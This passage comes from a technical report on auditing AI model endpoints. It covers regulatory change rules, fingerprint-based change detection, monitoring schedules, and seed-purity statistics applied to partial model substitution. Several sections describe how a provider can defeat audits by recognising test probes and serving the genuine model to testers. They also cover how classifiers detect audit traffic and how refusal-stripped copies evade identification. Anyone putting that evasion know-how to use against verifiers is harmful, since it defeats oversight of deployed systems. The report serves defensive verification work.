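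The EU's Code of Practice sets out measures that providers can adopt to meet their duties. Abraham and Bucknall write that it covers documentation, monitoring and reports of updates. They find that the Act and the Code often use words such as "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation. They also note that the computation threshold misses many changes outside the weights.

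California uses similar language in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most advanced models, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. That sentence does not specify how large a modification must be, or whether a new classifier around unchanged weights would count. From 2027, a state department will advise the legislature each year on updating some of the law's definitions. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified".

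The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more precise arrangement for medical devices that use AI. It lets a device's maker submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The maker can then make those changes without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a law firm's analysis, notes that such plans may be particularly useful for devices that evolve over time.

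For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the accuracy the retrained version must reach. CertClaim's list also fixes the permitted changes in advance, but it has no equivalent of the accuracy requirement. An AI developer could combine the two by filing a list of permitted configurations with the safety results each must achieve. Such a plan works for foreseeable changes, such as a switch to 8-bit weights. It would be less useful when a developer has to change a classifier within days to stop a new attack, though the component trigger would at least leave a record of the change.

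### Optimising for the test

Any fixed threshold gives providers a reason to keep the answers to the test prompts stable while the model's other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this objection to their proposal. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders private ones, which they expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Rotating prompts requires knowing how the evaluated model would have answered each new one. A verifier who can still run that model can write new prompts at any time. Otherwise, the verifier has to record the model's answers to a reserve of prompts at the time of the evaluation. A reserve of 2,400 prompts would last a year at 200 a month.

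Private prompts help only if the provider can't recognise them. Lu and colleagues simulated a provider that spots some of CertClaim's probes and sends them to the genuine model. CertClaim detected the 4-bit Qwen copy in every audit when the provider recognised none of the probes, but in only 15% of audits when the provider recognised half. The copy without refusals was harder to hide, but its detection rate fell to 32% when the provider recognised nine probes in ten.

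The coding tasks can also reveal an audit. A simple text classifier trained on ten leaked audits recognised at least 99.6% of the audits that used invented tasks, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary requests. When the audits instead used real bug reports from the same software projects that other customers were working on, the classifier recognised at most 1.1% of the audits, about what chance would produce, even after training on 300 leaked ones. Audits that test refusals will be harder to disguise, because dangerous requests are rare in ordinary traffic and many providers already run classifiers to find them.

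## Watching an endpoint for change with short fingerprints

An audit on the scale of CertClaim takes dozens of coding sessions, and the provider can change the system the day after the audit ends. To watch an endpoint between audits, a verifier needs a test small enough to repeat daily or hourly for months. Such tests rely on a *fingerprint*, a compact record of a model's outputs that the verifier can compare with later outputs.

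### Exact hashes and numerical noise

The simplest fingerprint is a *behavioural hash*. The verifier sends a fixed list of prompts at temperature 0, joins the answers into one text and computes its SHA-256 hash. If every answer is the same next month, the hash will be the same too.

Suppose one prompt asks for a colour, and the model's raw scores are 17.250 for "blue" and 17.249 for "green". At temperature 0 the software answers "blue". Another of the provider's machines rounds slightly differently and gets 17.249 and 17.250, so it answers "green". The hash changes completely, even though the weights are the same. It would also change completely if the provider swapped in another company's model, so the verifier can't tell the two cases apart.

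Near ties like this are common. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked each of 165 hosted models 40 one-word questions, three times each at temperature 0. The answer was the same every time for 90.4% of questions with a single provider, and for 84.5% when several providers' answers were pooled. At the single-provider rate, if 20 such questions varied independently, all 20 would get steady answers only about 13% of the time. Longer answers contain more tokens that noise could change.

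A verifier who stores the answers instead of their hash can count how many changed and tolerate a few. But this still discards most of the information, because an answer of "blue" looks the same whether "blue" was slightly or much more probable than the next option.

### Tracking log-probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor based on the token probabilities that some APIs return, usually as logarithms. The monitor sends the single letter "x" as a prompt and requests one token of output. The provider returns the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely first tokens, and the monitor does not use the generated text.

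The log-probabilities vary a little from one request to the next, so the verifier repeats the request and averages. With ten requests, the noise in the average is about a third of the noise in a single reading. The distance between two sets of readings is

S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

Here n is the number of different tokens, and ā_i and b̄_i are token i's average log-probabilities in the earlier and later sets. If one token's average moves from −0.32 to −0.36 and another's from −1.30 to −1.20, S is (0.04 + 0.10)/2 = 0.07. The first token's probability has fallen from about 73% to 70%. A permutation test, as in model equality testing, then gives the p-value.

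To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers created TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model, some barely different from the original. Some copies are trained further on 1 to 512 conversations. Others have a share of their weights set to zero, or random noise added to every weight. The researchers applied TinyChange to five small models with public weights and compared three methods by AUC, the accuracy measure used in the CertClaim study.

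| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's price. Log-probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the algebra questions cost more than 2,000 times as much. Log-probability tracking was also better at detecting the smallest changes. It still had an AUC of at least 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was set to zero, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and model equality testing needed half. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. In one test model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000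 times less than one ordinary step.

The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models with public weights. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had written to four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

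The live monitor was much less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest. The researchers reported a change only if S was above 1 and far outside the endpoint's usual range. An S of 1 means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so a single step of fine-tuning would probably have gone unreported. They had reason to be strict, since hourly tests of 189 endpoints at a 1% false alarm rate would produce more than 16,000 false alarms a year.

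A superficial change to the tokenizer probably triggered at least one alarm, since the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed.

The main limit is that most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) returned them, including endpoints for xAI's models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open models. A provider can also make log-probabilities more expensive to obtain, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter.

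### Prompts on the border between two tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, presents a method for the remaining endpoints, which return only text. The method looks for *border inputs*, prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. These near ties ruin a behavioural hash, but they make good detectors because a tiny change in the weights can break the tie.

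Suppose the two leading tokens' raw scores differ by Δ. At temperature T, the first token's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

The table shows what happens when a small change in the weights raises the first token's score by 0.01.

| Gap before the change | Temperature | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50.25% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0 | 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |
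| 1 | 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The same change is nearly invisible at temperature 1 and obvious at 0.001, provided the tokens were tied. To compare the signal with the noise, let δ be the small shift in the gap. The probability moves by about p(1 − p)δ/T, and the random variation of a single answer is √(p(1 − p)). The square of their ratio is

SNR² = p(1 − p) × δ²/T²

At a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. With any gap, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of tied tokens and almost any small change in the weights. Exact ties should be extremely rare in theory, but limited numerical precision and variation between runs make them fairly easy to find.

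The method, called B3IT, works as follows.

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep five that give more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five another 50 times to record how its answers are normally divided.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the record.

If a prompt's answers normally split evenly between two tokens, a change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model settles on one token. One prompt is not enough to detect this, because three answers will all agree a quarter of the time even without a change. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is only about 0.1%.

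On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. For a single fine-tuning step, its AUC was 0.87. The best text-only competitor, a version of model equality testing at temperature 0, reached an AUC of 0.88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 live endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for reasoning tokens. All 131 endpoints were cheap, so these rates may not apply to the most expensive models. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first output token was not visible.

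The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Only one has direct confirmation. Together AI's changelog records that on 29 January 2026 the host began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion.

### Detecting a change and naming a model

Both monitors compare an endpoint's current behavior with its earlier behavior, so they can show that something changed but not which model is now running. Identification methods compare the endpoint with a library of known models. To work well, these methods must ignore many of the differences that a change detector looks for.

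In *LLMmap*, the best-known early example, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that different models answer differently but that any one model answers much the same way under any system prompt or temperature. Asking a model its name is unreliable. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, claimed to be GPT-4. Questions about a model's training data work better, because even invented answers tend to be characteristic of the model. They trained a classifier on answers collected under many system prompts and settings. With eight questions, it identified 42 model versions with 95.3% accuracy under settings not used in training.

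LLMmap's weakest result, about 85%, was for Llama 3 70B, which it confused with a fine-tuned copy of the same model. Its tolerance for different settings made such errors more likely, and they matter for safety. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tested LLMmap on models edited to stop refusing harmful requests, and it generally identified them as the originals. LLMmap was designed to recognise a model despite alterations, but a regulator needs to know that the refusals are gone.

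FLIPS is designed to identify the exact configuration. It prompts a model for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and measures how the result departs from true randomness. With 32 requests, it identified the right configuration 77% of the time from among 237 configurations of 25 models, compared with at most 33% for an adapted LLMmap. But it was poor at recognising configurations outside its library, and a provider's latest secret change is likely to produce one. When a tenth of the configurations were new, it flagged only 41% of them as new, and 77% of its flags were wrong.

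Bruckner compared the distributions of one-word answers at temperature 1. With all 40 questions and a threshold set to make both errors equally common, the method rejected genuine models 7.3% of the time and accepted wrong ones just as often. That false-alarm rate is too high for a daily check. Verification was also less accurate when the reference answers came from a different host.

Token counts can also help identify a model, as Xi showed with the anonymous model Ox Alpha. For the same prompts, its reported count was always 75 tokens higher than GLM-5.3's, which suggested the same tokenizer and a hidden system prompt of fixed length. Two unrelated models also showed a constant difference on short prompts, but not on longer ones. The test could not distinguish GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 because they share a tokenizer.

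The most accurate of the newer methods, from *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), uses questions about obscure numbers, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Every model correctly gives the boiling point of water, and a model asked about something too obscure gives a different answer each time. Between these extremes, a model often repeats one answer, right or wrong, that other models don't give.

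Fang and colleagues first measure how often the genuine model's answers differ from its own stored answers. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was 4.3% over 681 questions. The test allows for uncertainty in that rate and for chance, so it reports a difference when roughly 8% of an endpoint's answers differ from the stored ones. On 16 production models, it detected all 155 substitutions of a model in the same price class or a cheaper one, including 12 within the same model family, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were among the hardest to separate, and a simpler rule with a fixed margin of seven percentage points missed that pair. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the initial cost of finding the questions.

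KBF is less useful for detecting small alterations. It flagged none of nine endpoints serving versions of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, most of them at reduced precision. More seriously, Lu and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged an honest Qwen3.5-27B service in 67.5% of audits when the provider used a standard reasoning preset. After they calibrated it against all nine permitted configurations, its AUC for the hardest altered copy was 0.04, far worse than guessing. Fang and colleagues had mostly varied role prompts, temperature and added documents, and their substitutes were different models. Their results therefore support using KBF to tell one named version from another, but are weak evidence that it would detect edits to a version's weights.

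### A monitoring schedule

A verifier who tests an endpoint every day at a 1% false alarm rate should expect 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is about 97%. The verifier can reduce false alarms in several ways, each of which affects how soon they notice a real change.

One way to limit false alarms is to correct for the number of tests. For daily tests, dividing 5% by 365 gives a false alarm rate of 0.0137% per test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5% at most. Another is to repeat the test with new answers after every alarm and report a change only if the second test also fails. If each test has a 1% false alarm rate, both would fail by chance 0.01% of the time, or about once in 27 years.

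A third approach adds up weak evidence from day to day. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) places this kind of monitoring in the tradition of *change-point detection*, which statisticians have studied since the 1950s and which aims to detect changes quickly while limiting false alarms. In a simple version called CUSUM, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest for log-probabilities, the verifier keeps a running total. Suppose each day's test score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when nothing has changed. Each day, the verifier adds the score minus 0.75 to the total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and reports a change when the total passes 5.

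The table compares the four rules on a large change, which raises the average score to 3, and a small change, which raises it to 1.5. The delay is the average number of daily checks up to and including the alarm.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Delay, large change | Delay, small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test at 1% | 3.65 | 1.3 days | 4.9 days |
| Single test at 0.0137% | 0.05 | 3.8 days | 62 days |
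| Test at 1%, then a confirming test | 0.04 | 1.8 days | 24 days |
| Running total | 0.04 | 2.6 days | 7.3 days |

The confirming test is better than the correction in every column and requires only a few extra tests a year. The running total is slightly slower to detect large changes but much faster to detect small ones.

Even taking a week to detect a change may be too slow. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too agreeable and withdrew it within four days. In four daily checks, the rule with a confirming test would catch a large change 96% of the time, but a small one only 16%. A weekly test would have had a four in seven chance of falling within those four days. Hourly checks would help, and they cost almost nothing with log-probabilities.

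These figures assume that the daily results are independent, but every test uses the same baseline. If the baseline is unusual, alarms will recur, and a confirming test against the same baseline won't help much. The verifier should therefore record a baseline much larger than each daily sample, as B3IT does with 50 answers to each prompt instead of three. The verifier should also wait a few hours before the confirming test, so that a temporary fault on one machine has time to pass.

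*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a working monitor that accumulates evidence in a similar way. Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests. In trials, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit weights at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

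On live endpoints, the monitor reported no changes to the model Kimi K2 at its developer, Moonshot, but over the same period it reported a change at almost every fingerprint at the host DeepInfra. When an endpoint varies that much, an alarm is weak evidence that the provider has updated the model. In December 2025 the monitor correctly flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Because an alarm can have causes other than a model update, it should lead to further tests, starting with the safety questions used in the original evaluation.

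### When to record the baseline

A monitor can't detect changes made before it recorded its baseline. Suppose an auditor evaluates a model in March, the provider retrains it in April, and the public gets the retrained version in May. A monitor that starts on launch day could run for a year without an alarm. That would show that the launched system had stayed the same, but the auditor's findings would describe a model that no customer had used.

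The evaluator should therefore record the fingerprint during the evaluation, on the same system and with the same settings as the safety tests. But the provider may move the model to different machines or software for the launch, and a sensitive fingerprint may then raise an alarm even if the weights are identical. Knowledge questions are less sensitive to such changes. Fang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five providers, and their method accepted all five.

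An evaluator can record both kinds of fingerprint. On launch day, the evaluator can use the knowledge questions to check whether the public version is plausibly the evaluated one, and record a new log-probability or border-input baseline for daily monitoring. Because an edited copy might still answer the knowledge questions correctly, the evaluator also needs to repeat some of the safety tests that day.

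Such a record can remain useful for months. Fang and colleagues retested 11 endpoints 179 days after their first measurements, and 10 still matched. For the eleventh, GLM-5, 16.5% of the stored answers did not match, up from 4.2%.

Leshin and colleagues' monitor adopts a new baseline after each change it detects, so that one change doesn't keep setting off alarms. A verifier who does the same should also keep the original record from the evaluation, to measure total drift and to check whether a provider that promises to restore the evaluated version has done so.

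## Checking whether every request reaches the evaluated model

The monitors described so far treat an endpoint as a single system. But a provider can serve the evaluated model to most requests and something else to the rest, often for ordinary reasons. It may release a new version to a few users first, or redirect requests when its machines are busy. It may also send some requests to a cheaper model, with or without telling customers. In Parikh's audit, one host let DeepSeek V4 Flash reason on only some requests, in effect providing two different services under the same name.

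Seed officials would call this a problem of purity, and plant examiners have long used a simple calculation to decide how many plants to inspect.

### Counting off-types in a sample

UPOV's *TGP/8/5*, a guide to the statistics of variety trials, starts from a *population standard*. This is the largest share of off-types a variety may have if somebody could examine every plant. In practice examiners grow a sample of n plants and accept the variety if they find no more than k off-types. If the true share of off-types is p, the probability of acceptance is

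P(accept) = Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i plants out of n. Suppose the standard is 1% and examiners allow two off-types among 60 plants. A variety with 5% off-types will show none in 4.6% of samples, one in 14.5% and two in 22.6%, so it passes about 42% of the time. The table shows the error rates that UPOV gives for this rule and some alternatives.

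| Plants | Off-types allowed | Rejected with 1% off-types | Accepted with 2% | Accepted with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1 | 10% | 71% | 25% |
| 60 | 2 | 2% | 88% | 42% |
| 60 | 3 | 0.3% | 97% | 65% |
| 120, over two years | 3 | 3% | 78% | 15% |

With 60 plants, examiners can protect breeders of good varieties or catch bad ones, but they can't do both well. For a single year of testing, UPOV considers the best balance to be 53 plants with one off-type allowed. Adding a second year helps more, cutting the acceptance rate for varieties with 5% off-types from 42% to 15% with hardly any more wrongful rejections.

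Examiners can also stop after the first year if a variety has too many off-types. UPOV's *Trial Design and Techniques Used in the Examination of Distinctness* (2010), an earlier edition of the guide, describes a rule that rejects a variety with more than two off-types in the first year. Otherwise, the rule requires a second year and accepts the variety if it has no more than three off-types in total. This rule wrongly rejects 4% of varieties at the standard and accepts 13% of those with 5% off-types.

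Accepting early is riskier. In one UPOV example, examiners allow up to three off-types among 100 plants, but they look at 20 first and accept the variety at once if they find none. By the formula above, a variety with 5% off-types passes about 46% of the time with this shortcut, compared with 26% if examiners always look at all 100 plants.

Officials who check certified seed in control plots under the OECD Seed Schemes fail a plot if its count of off-types reaches the *reject number*. Suppose the standard is one off-type in 1,000 plants and the plot has 4,000 plants. Seed exactly at the standard produces four off-types on average, but by chance it produces eight or more about 5.1% of the time and nine or more about 2.1% of the time. The reject number therefore has to be nine to keep wrongful failures below 5%.

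Seed with five times the permitted off-types would pass this plot only about once in 500 trials. The 60-plant trial is much weaker because seed exactly at the permitted rate would produce less than one off-type on average, so chance has a large effect on the count. In the British pea trial, which has 440 plants and allows eight off-types, a variety with 5% off-types would pass less than once in 1,000 trials.

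### The same calculation for model responses

Suppose a provider sends a share q of requests to another model, and a verifier recognises each response from that model with probability s. If the verifier never mistakes a genuine response for a foreign one, the probability of missing the other model in n queries is

P(miss) = (1 − q × s)^n

If 5% of requests go to another model and the verifier recognises every response from it, the chance of detecting none in 60 queries is 4.6%. If the verifier recognises only 60% of those responses, the chance rises to 16%. The table shows how many queries give a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

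| Share sent elsewhere | Always recognised | Recognised 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

These figures are optimistic because a real classifier also flags some genuine responses. If it flags 2% of them, a sample of 60 will contain at least one flag about 70% of the time even when the provider is honest. The verifier therefore needs a reject number, set using the classifier's false alarm rate in place of the population standard. With 60 responses and a reject number of four, the verifier wrongly rejects an honest provider about 3% of the time but detects the 5% substitution only about a third of the time, still assuming 60% recognition. With 400 responses and a reject number of 14, wrongful rejections stay near 3% and the detection rate rises to about 93%.

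A provider may also have declared that it sends some requests to another model, as Anthropic does for flagged requests to Claude Fable 5.1. The declared share can then serve as a population standard. Suppose the evaluation assumed that 1% of ordinary requests would reach the fallback model. If every response clearly identifies the model that wrote it, a verifier can use the limit in UPOV's tables, which is up to nine fallback responses in a sample of 500.

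### Why a response is harder to judge than a plant

A pea plant shows dozens of characteristics at once and stays in the field for months. When examiners aren't sure about a plant, UPOV advises them to mark it, photograph it and ask other experts, and to observe the variety for another season if needed. A model's response, however, is a single random draw that two different models could both have produced. If the verifier sends the prompt again, the provider may route it somewhere else.

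The more similar two models are, the less one response reveals about which of them wrote it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of classifier to tell the answers of four open models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training examples from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7% in every case, about the same as guessing. In earlier work by other researchers, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in telling unrelated models apart, and about 80% in telling larger models from smaller ones in the same family.

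The number of responses an audit needs depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose 5% of requests go to a substitute model, the classifier is equally accurate on both models' responses, and the verifier wants a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection. At 98% accuracy the verifier needs roughly 200 responses, and at 80% about 2,000. At 50% no number is enough, because the classifier flags both models' responses equally often. The verifier also has to know which substitute to train the classifier on.

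If the provider keeps each conversation on one model, the verifier needs fewer questions when it classifies whole conversations instead of single responses. Suppose it uses the classifier with 80% accuracy, asks five questions per conversation, and flags a conversation only if the classifier attributes at least four of the answers to another model. If the errors are independent, this wrongly flags only 0.7% of conversations with the evaluated model and correctly flags 74% of those with another model. About 180 conversations, or 900 questions, then give the same reliability as 2,000 separate responses.

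### Why pooled tests lose power

Tests such as model equality testing don't classify single responses, so the verifier doesn't need to know the substitute. But if a share q of the answers comes from another model, the test sees a mixture:

P_mixed = (1 − q) × P_genuine + q × P_other

If a fraction q of requests goes to a substitute model, the resulting mixture differs from the genuine model by q times the full difference between the two models. Model equality testing uses a distance called the MMD, which depends on the square of that difference, so the distance is q² times what it would be under full substitution. Suppose the genuine model refuses 98% of a set of dangerous requests and the substitute refuses 88%. If every request goes to the substitute, the distance based on refusals is 0.10², or 0.01. If only 20% do, the overall refusal rate is 96% and the distance is 0.02², or 0.0004, which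 is 25 times smaller.

A verifier using a pooled test can compensate for partial substitution by collecting more answers. It needs about 25 times as many when 20% of requests are substituted as when all of them are, and 400 times as many at 5%. Halving the substituted share quadruples the number needed, but would only double it if the verifier could recognise individual responses from another model without error.

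Cai and colleagues measured the effect by mixing answers from 70-billion-weight Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions. Gao and colleagues had always detected a complete switch to the 8-bit Llama 3 70B, but their test's power fell to about 5% when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version. The false alarm rate was also 5%, so the test was about as likely to flag an honest provider as one mixing in 8-bit answers.

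Benchmark scores have a similar weakness. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Cai and colleagues measured Llama 3 70B at 78.2% and the much smaller Llama 3 8B at 62.8%. A provider that sent a fifth of requests to the smaller model would score about 75.1%, 3.1 points below the genuine model. With 500 questions, the score's standard error is about 1.9 points, so an auditor could easily mistake the drop for chance. An 8-bit copy of the larger model scored 77.8%, so sending it a fifth of requests would lower the score by less than a tenth of a point.

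Mixing weakens the rank-based test in much the same way. On everyday conversations, Zhu and colleagues detected 4-bit Gemma 2 9B in 39% of trials, averaged over substituted shares from zero to 100%. The detection rate should only rise with the share, so the rate at a 20% share can't exceed the average over larger shares. That average is at most 0.39/0.8, or 49%, and the rate at a 20% share is probably much lower. The corresponding limit for model equality testing is 27%.

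Detection also depends on the choice of prompts. On programming tasks, the rank-based test's average for the same Gemma copy was 14%, so its detection rate at a 20% share is at most 17%. For the hidden system prompts that told Gemma to ignore its safety rules, the lowest average was 86%, and the same reasoning gives a detection rate of at least 29% at a 20% share.

### Estimating the substituted share

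A verifier can use a difference in accuracy to calculate the minimum share of requests that another system handled. Wu and colleagues found that, for Claude Opus 5, one relay answered 41% of a set of questions correctly, while the official API answered all of them correctly. The other system must have handled about 59% of the requests if it got every question wrong, and more if it got some right.

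Miao and colleagues estimate the share more precisely from the answers to their short-list probes. For each candidate substitute, they calculate how probable the relay's answers would be under every possible share, then report the substitute and share that make the answers most probable.

Suppose the genuine model chooses "blue" 80% of the time and a candidate chooses it 20% of the time. If the relay returns "blue" 71% of the time, the estimated share is

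q = (80 − 71) / (80 − 20) = 15%

But a second candidate that chooses "blue" 50% of the time would give the same result at a share of 30%. One probe can't distinguish these explanations, so the method needs several probes on which the candidates have different preferences.

The method also needs many answers. With 50 answers to this probe, the standard error of the 15% estimate is about 11 percentage points. With 250 answers to probes as informative as this one, it is about 5 points, so the method could easily miss a share of 5%. In simulations based on recorded answers, Miao and colleagues found that the estimates became more precise with more requests.

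The estimate depends on three assumptions. The substitute must be among the candidates, each model must behave as it did when the researchers recorded it, and the relay must choose at random with the same probability for every request. A hidden system prompt on the genuine model would break the second assumption, and the estimate might then include a share for a model that the relay never used. Many legitimate routing systems would break the third assumption.

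### When routing depends on the user or the request

Companies often introduce a new version to a small group of users and keep each user on the same version. If 5% of accounts get the new version, a verifier with one account has a 95% chance of never seeing it, no matter how many queries they send. With 20 accounts, the chance of missing it is still 36%, and the verifier needs 59 accounts to bring it below 5%. This is the same calculation as before, with accounts in place of plants.

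A verifier who spreads 400 queries evenly over 20 accounts can also learn how the provider routes requests. If the provider sends a random 5% of requests to another model, most accounts will receive one or two responses from that model. If it assigns whole accounts to the other model, one account may receive 20 such responses while the others receive none. The total could be 20 in both cases, so the verifier should record the results for each account separately.

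A provider that redirects requests to another model only when its machines are overloaded may pass every test run at night, when demand is lower. A verifier therefore needs to spread its queries over regions, hours and days, with more of them where customers use the model most.

Routing can also depend on the request. A provider might send only 1% of all traffic to a fallback model but send it most requests about dangerous chemistry. Testing with sixty questions about cooking would not show how the fallback model answers those requests. An auditor who relies on a safety evaluation therefore needs to estimate the fallback model's share of traffic separately for each kind of request the evaluation covered.

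Repeated checks can pass when judged separately but fail when combined. In an example from UPOV, examiners find two off-types among 50 plants in each of two seasons. The variety passes if they judge each season separately, because the limit for 50 plants is two, but it fails if they add the seasons together, because the limit for 100 plants is three. A verifier who runs a small check every month should therefore decide in advance whether to combine the results. UPOV also warns examiners not to combine results from different lots of plant material. Similarly, a verifier should start a new count when the provider announces a new model snapshot.

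### When the provider recognises the tester

These calculations assume that the provider treats the verifier's requests like anyone else's. If the provider recognises all of them and answers them with the evaluated model, the verifier's data will look the same as if the provider were honest, and neither more queries nor a better statistical test will reveal the substitution.

Recognising only some test requests can also seriously distort the results. Suppose a provider sends half of ordinary requests to a cheaper model but recognises 90% of test requests and always answers those with the genuine model. The cheaper model then answers half of the remaining 10%, or 5% of all test requests. Even an accurate estimate of its share of test traffic would be only a tenth of its share of ordinary traffic. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the two shares may differ.

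Official seed sampling deals with a similar conflict of interest by not letting the seed company choose the sample. An auditor can do the equivalent for a model by drawing prompts from ordinary use and sending them through independent accounts that belong to different people in different places. If the auditor has only one account and the provider knows about it, the provider can choose which model the auditor tests, much as a seed company could if it supplied its own sample.

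A stronger version checks responses that customers have already received. Volunteers could record their requests, settings and answers, and an auditor could later choose some at random and run the same prompts on a reference copy. The provider could not have known which answers the auditor would choose. The rank-based test suits these records because it needs only one answer from the provider per prompt, although it still requires the model's weights. The records would have to include everything that affects the answer, such as earlier messages and attached documents, and volunteers would have to agree to let the auditor read them.

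Neither approach tests rare requests well. If one ordinary request in 1,000 concerns something dangerous, a random sample of 5,000 will contain about five. That sample can show which model most customers reach, but the auditor has to send dangerous requests deliberately to find out where they go. A provider may find those requests easier to recognise. A regulator with legal powers could ask the provider for its routing rules and compare them with what the independent accounts receive.

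## Telling a modified copy from an independent model

A verifier who discovers that a provider is serving a different model still doesn't know where it came from. It may be an altered copy of the evaluated model, such as a fine-tuned version, or another company may have trained it from scratch. Some of the evaluation's findings may still be useful if the model is a copy, but otherwise the evaluation describes an unrelated system. Plant breeders have had a legal test for this kind of question since 1991.

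### Essentially derived varieties

UPOV's treaty lets anyone use a protected plant variety to breed new ones. By the 1980s, a breeder could easily exploit this freedom by taking a competitor's successful maize, changing one minor characteristic through repeated crossing, and obtaining independent rights to a plant with almost the same genome. According to an account of the negotiations in UPOV's *Seminar on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2013), breeders wanted to stop such "plagiarism" without giving up the freedom to use one another's varieties.

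Under Article 14(5) of the treaty's 1991 version, a variety is *essentially derived* from an *initial variety* if it meets three conditions:

1. It comes predominantly from the initial variety, directly or through another derived variety, and keeps the essential characteristics that the initial variety's genes produce.
2. It is clearly distinguishable from the initial variety.
3. It matches the initial variety in those essential characteristics, except for differences that result from the act of derivation.

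The breeder of a derived variety can still obtain rights to it, but while the initial variety is protected, that variety's owner must also agree to any sales of the derived one.

UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2023) interpret the first condition strictly, requiring a derived variety to keep almost the whole genome of one initial variety. A variety with a single parent, such as a mutant or a gene-edited plant, automatically counts as predominantly derived. A variety with two parents can qualify through *backcrossing*, which means repeatedly crossing the offspring with one of the original parents. The offspring of the first cross get half their genes from the other parent, and each backcross halves that share on average. After six backcrosses the share is 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%, which is why Yu and Chung (2021), in *Plant Variety Protection*, put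 the share kept from the repeated parent above 99%.

The notes set no upper limit on the number of differences, which may even include essential characteristics. As the trade publication Fruitnet pointed out, a breeder could therefore keep rights over a derived variety that has changed significantly. Australia's law is narrower because it excludes any variety that differs from the initial one in an important feature rather than a cosmetic one.

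High similarity alone does not prove derivation. Two plants from the same cross may be nearly identical even though neither is the other's parent. Separate breeders who start from the same stock and select for the same qualities, such as early maturity, can also produce very similar plants. UPOV calls this *convergent breeding*.

### Similarity thresholds for lettuce and maize

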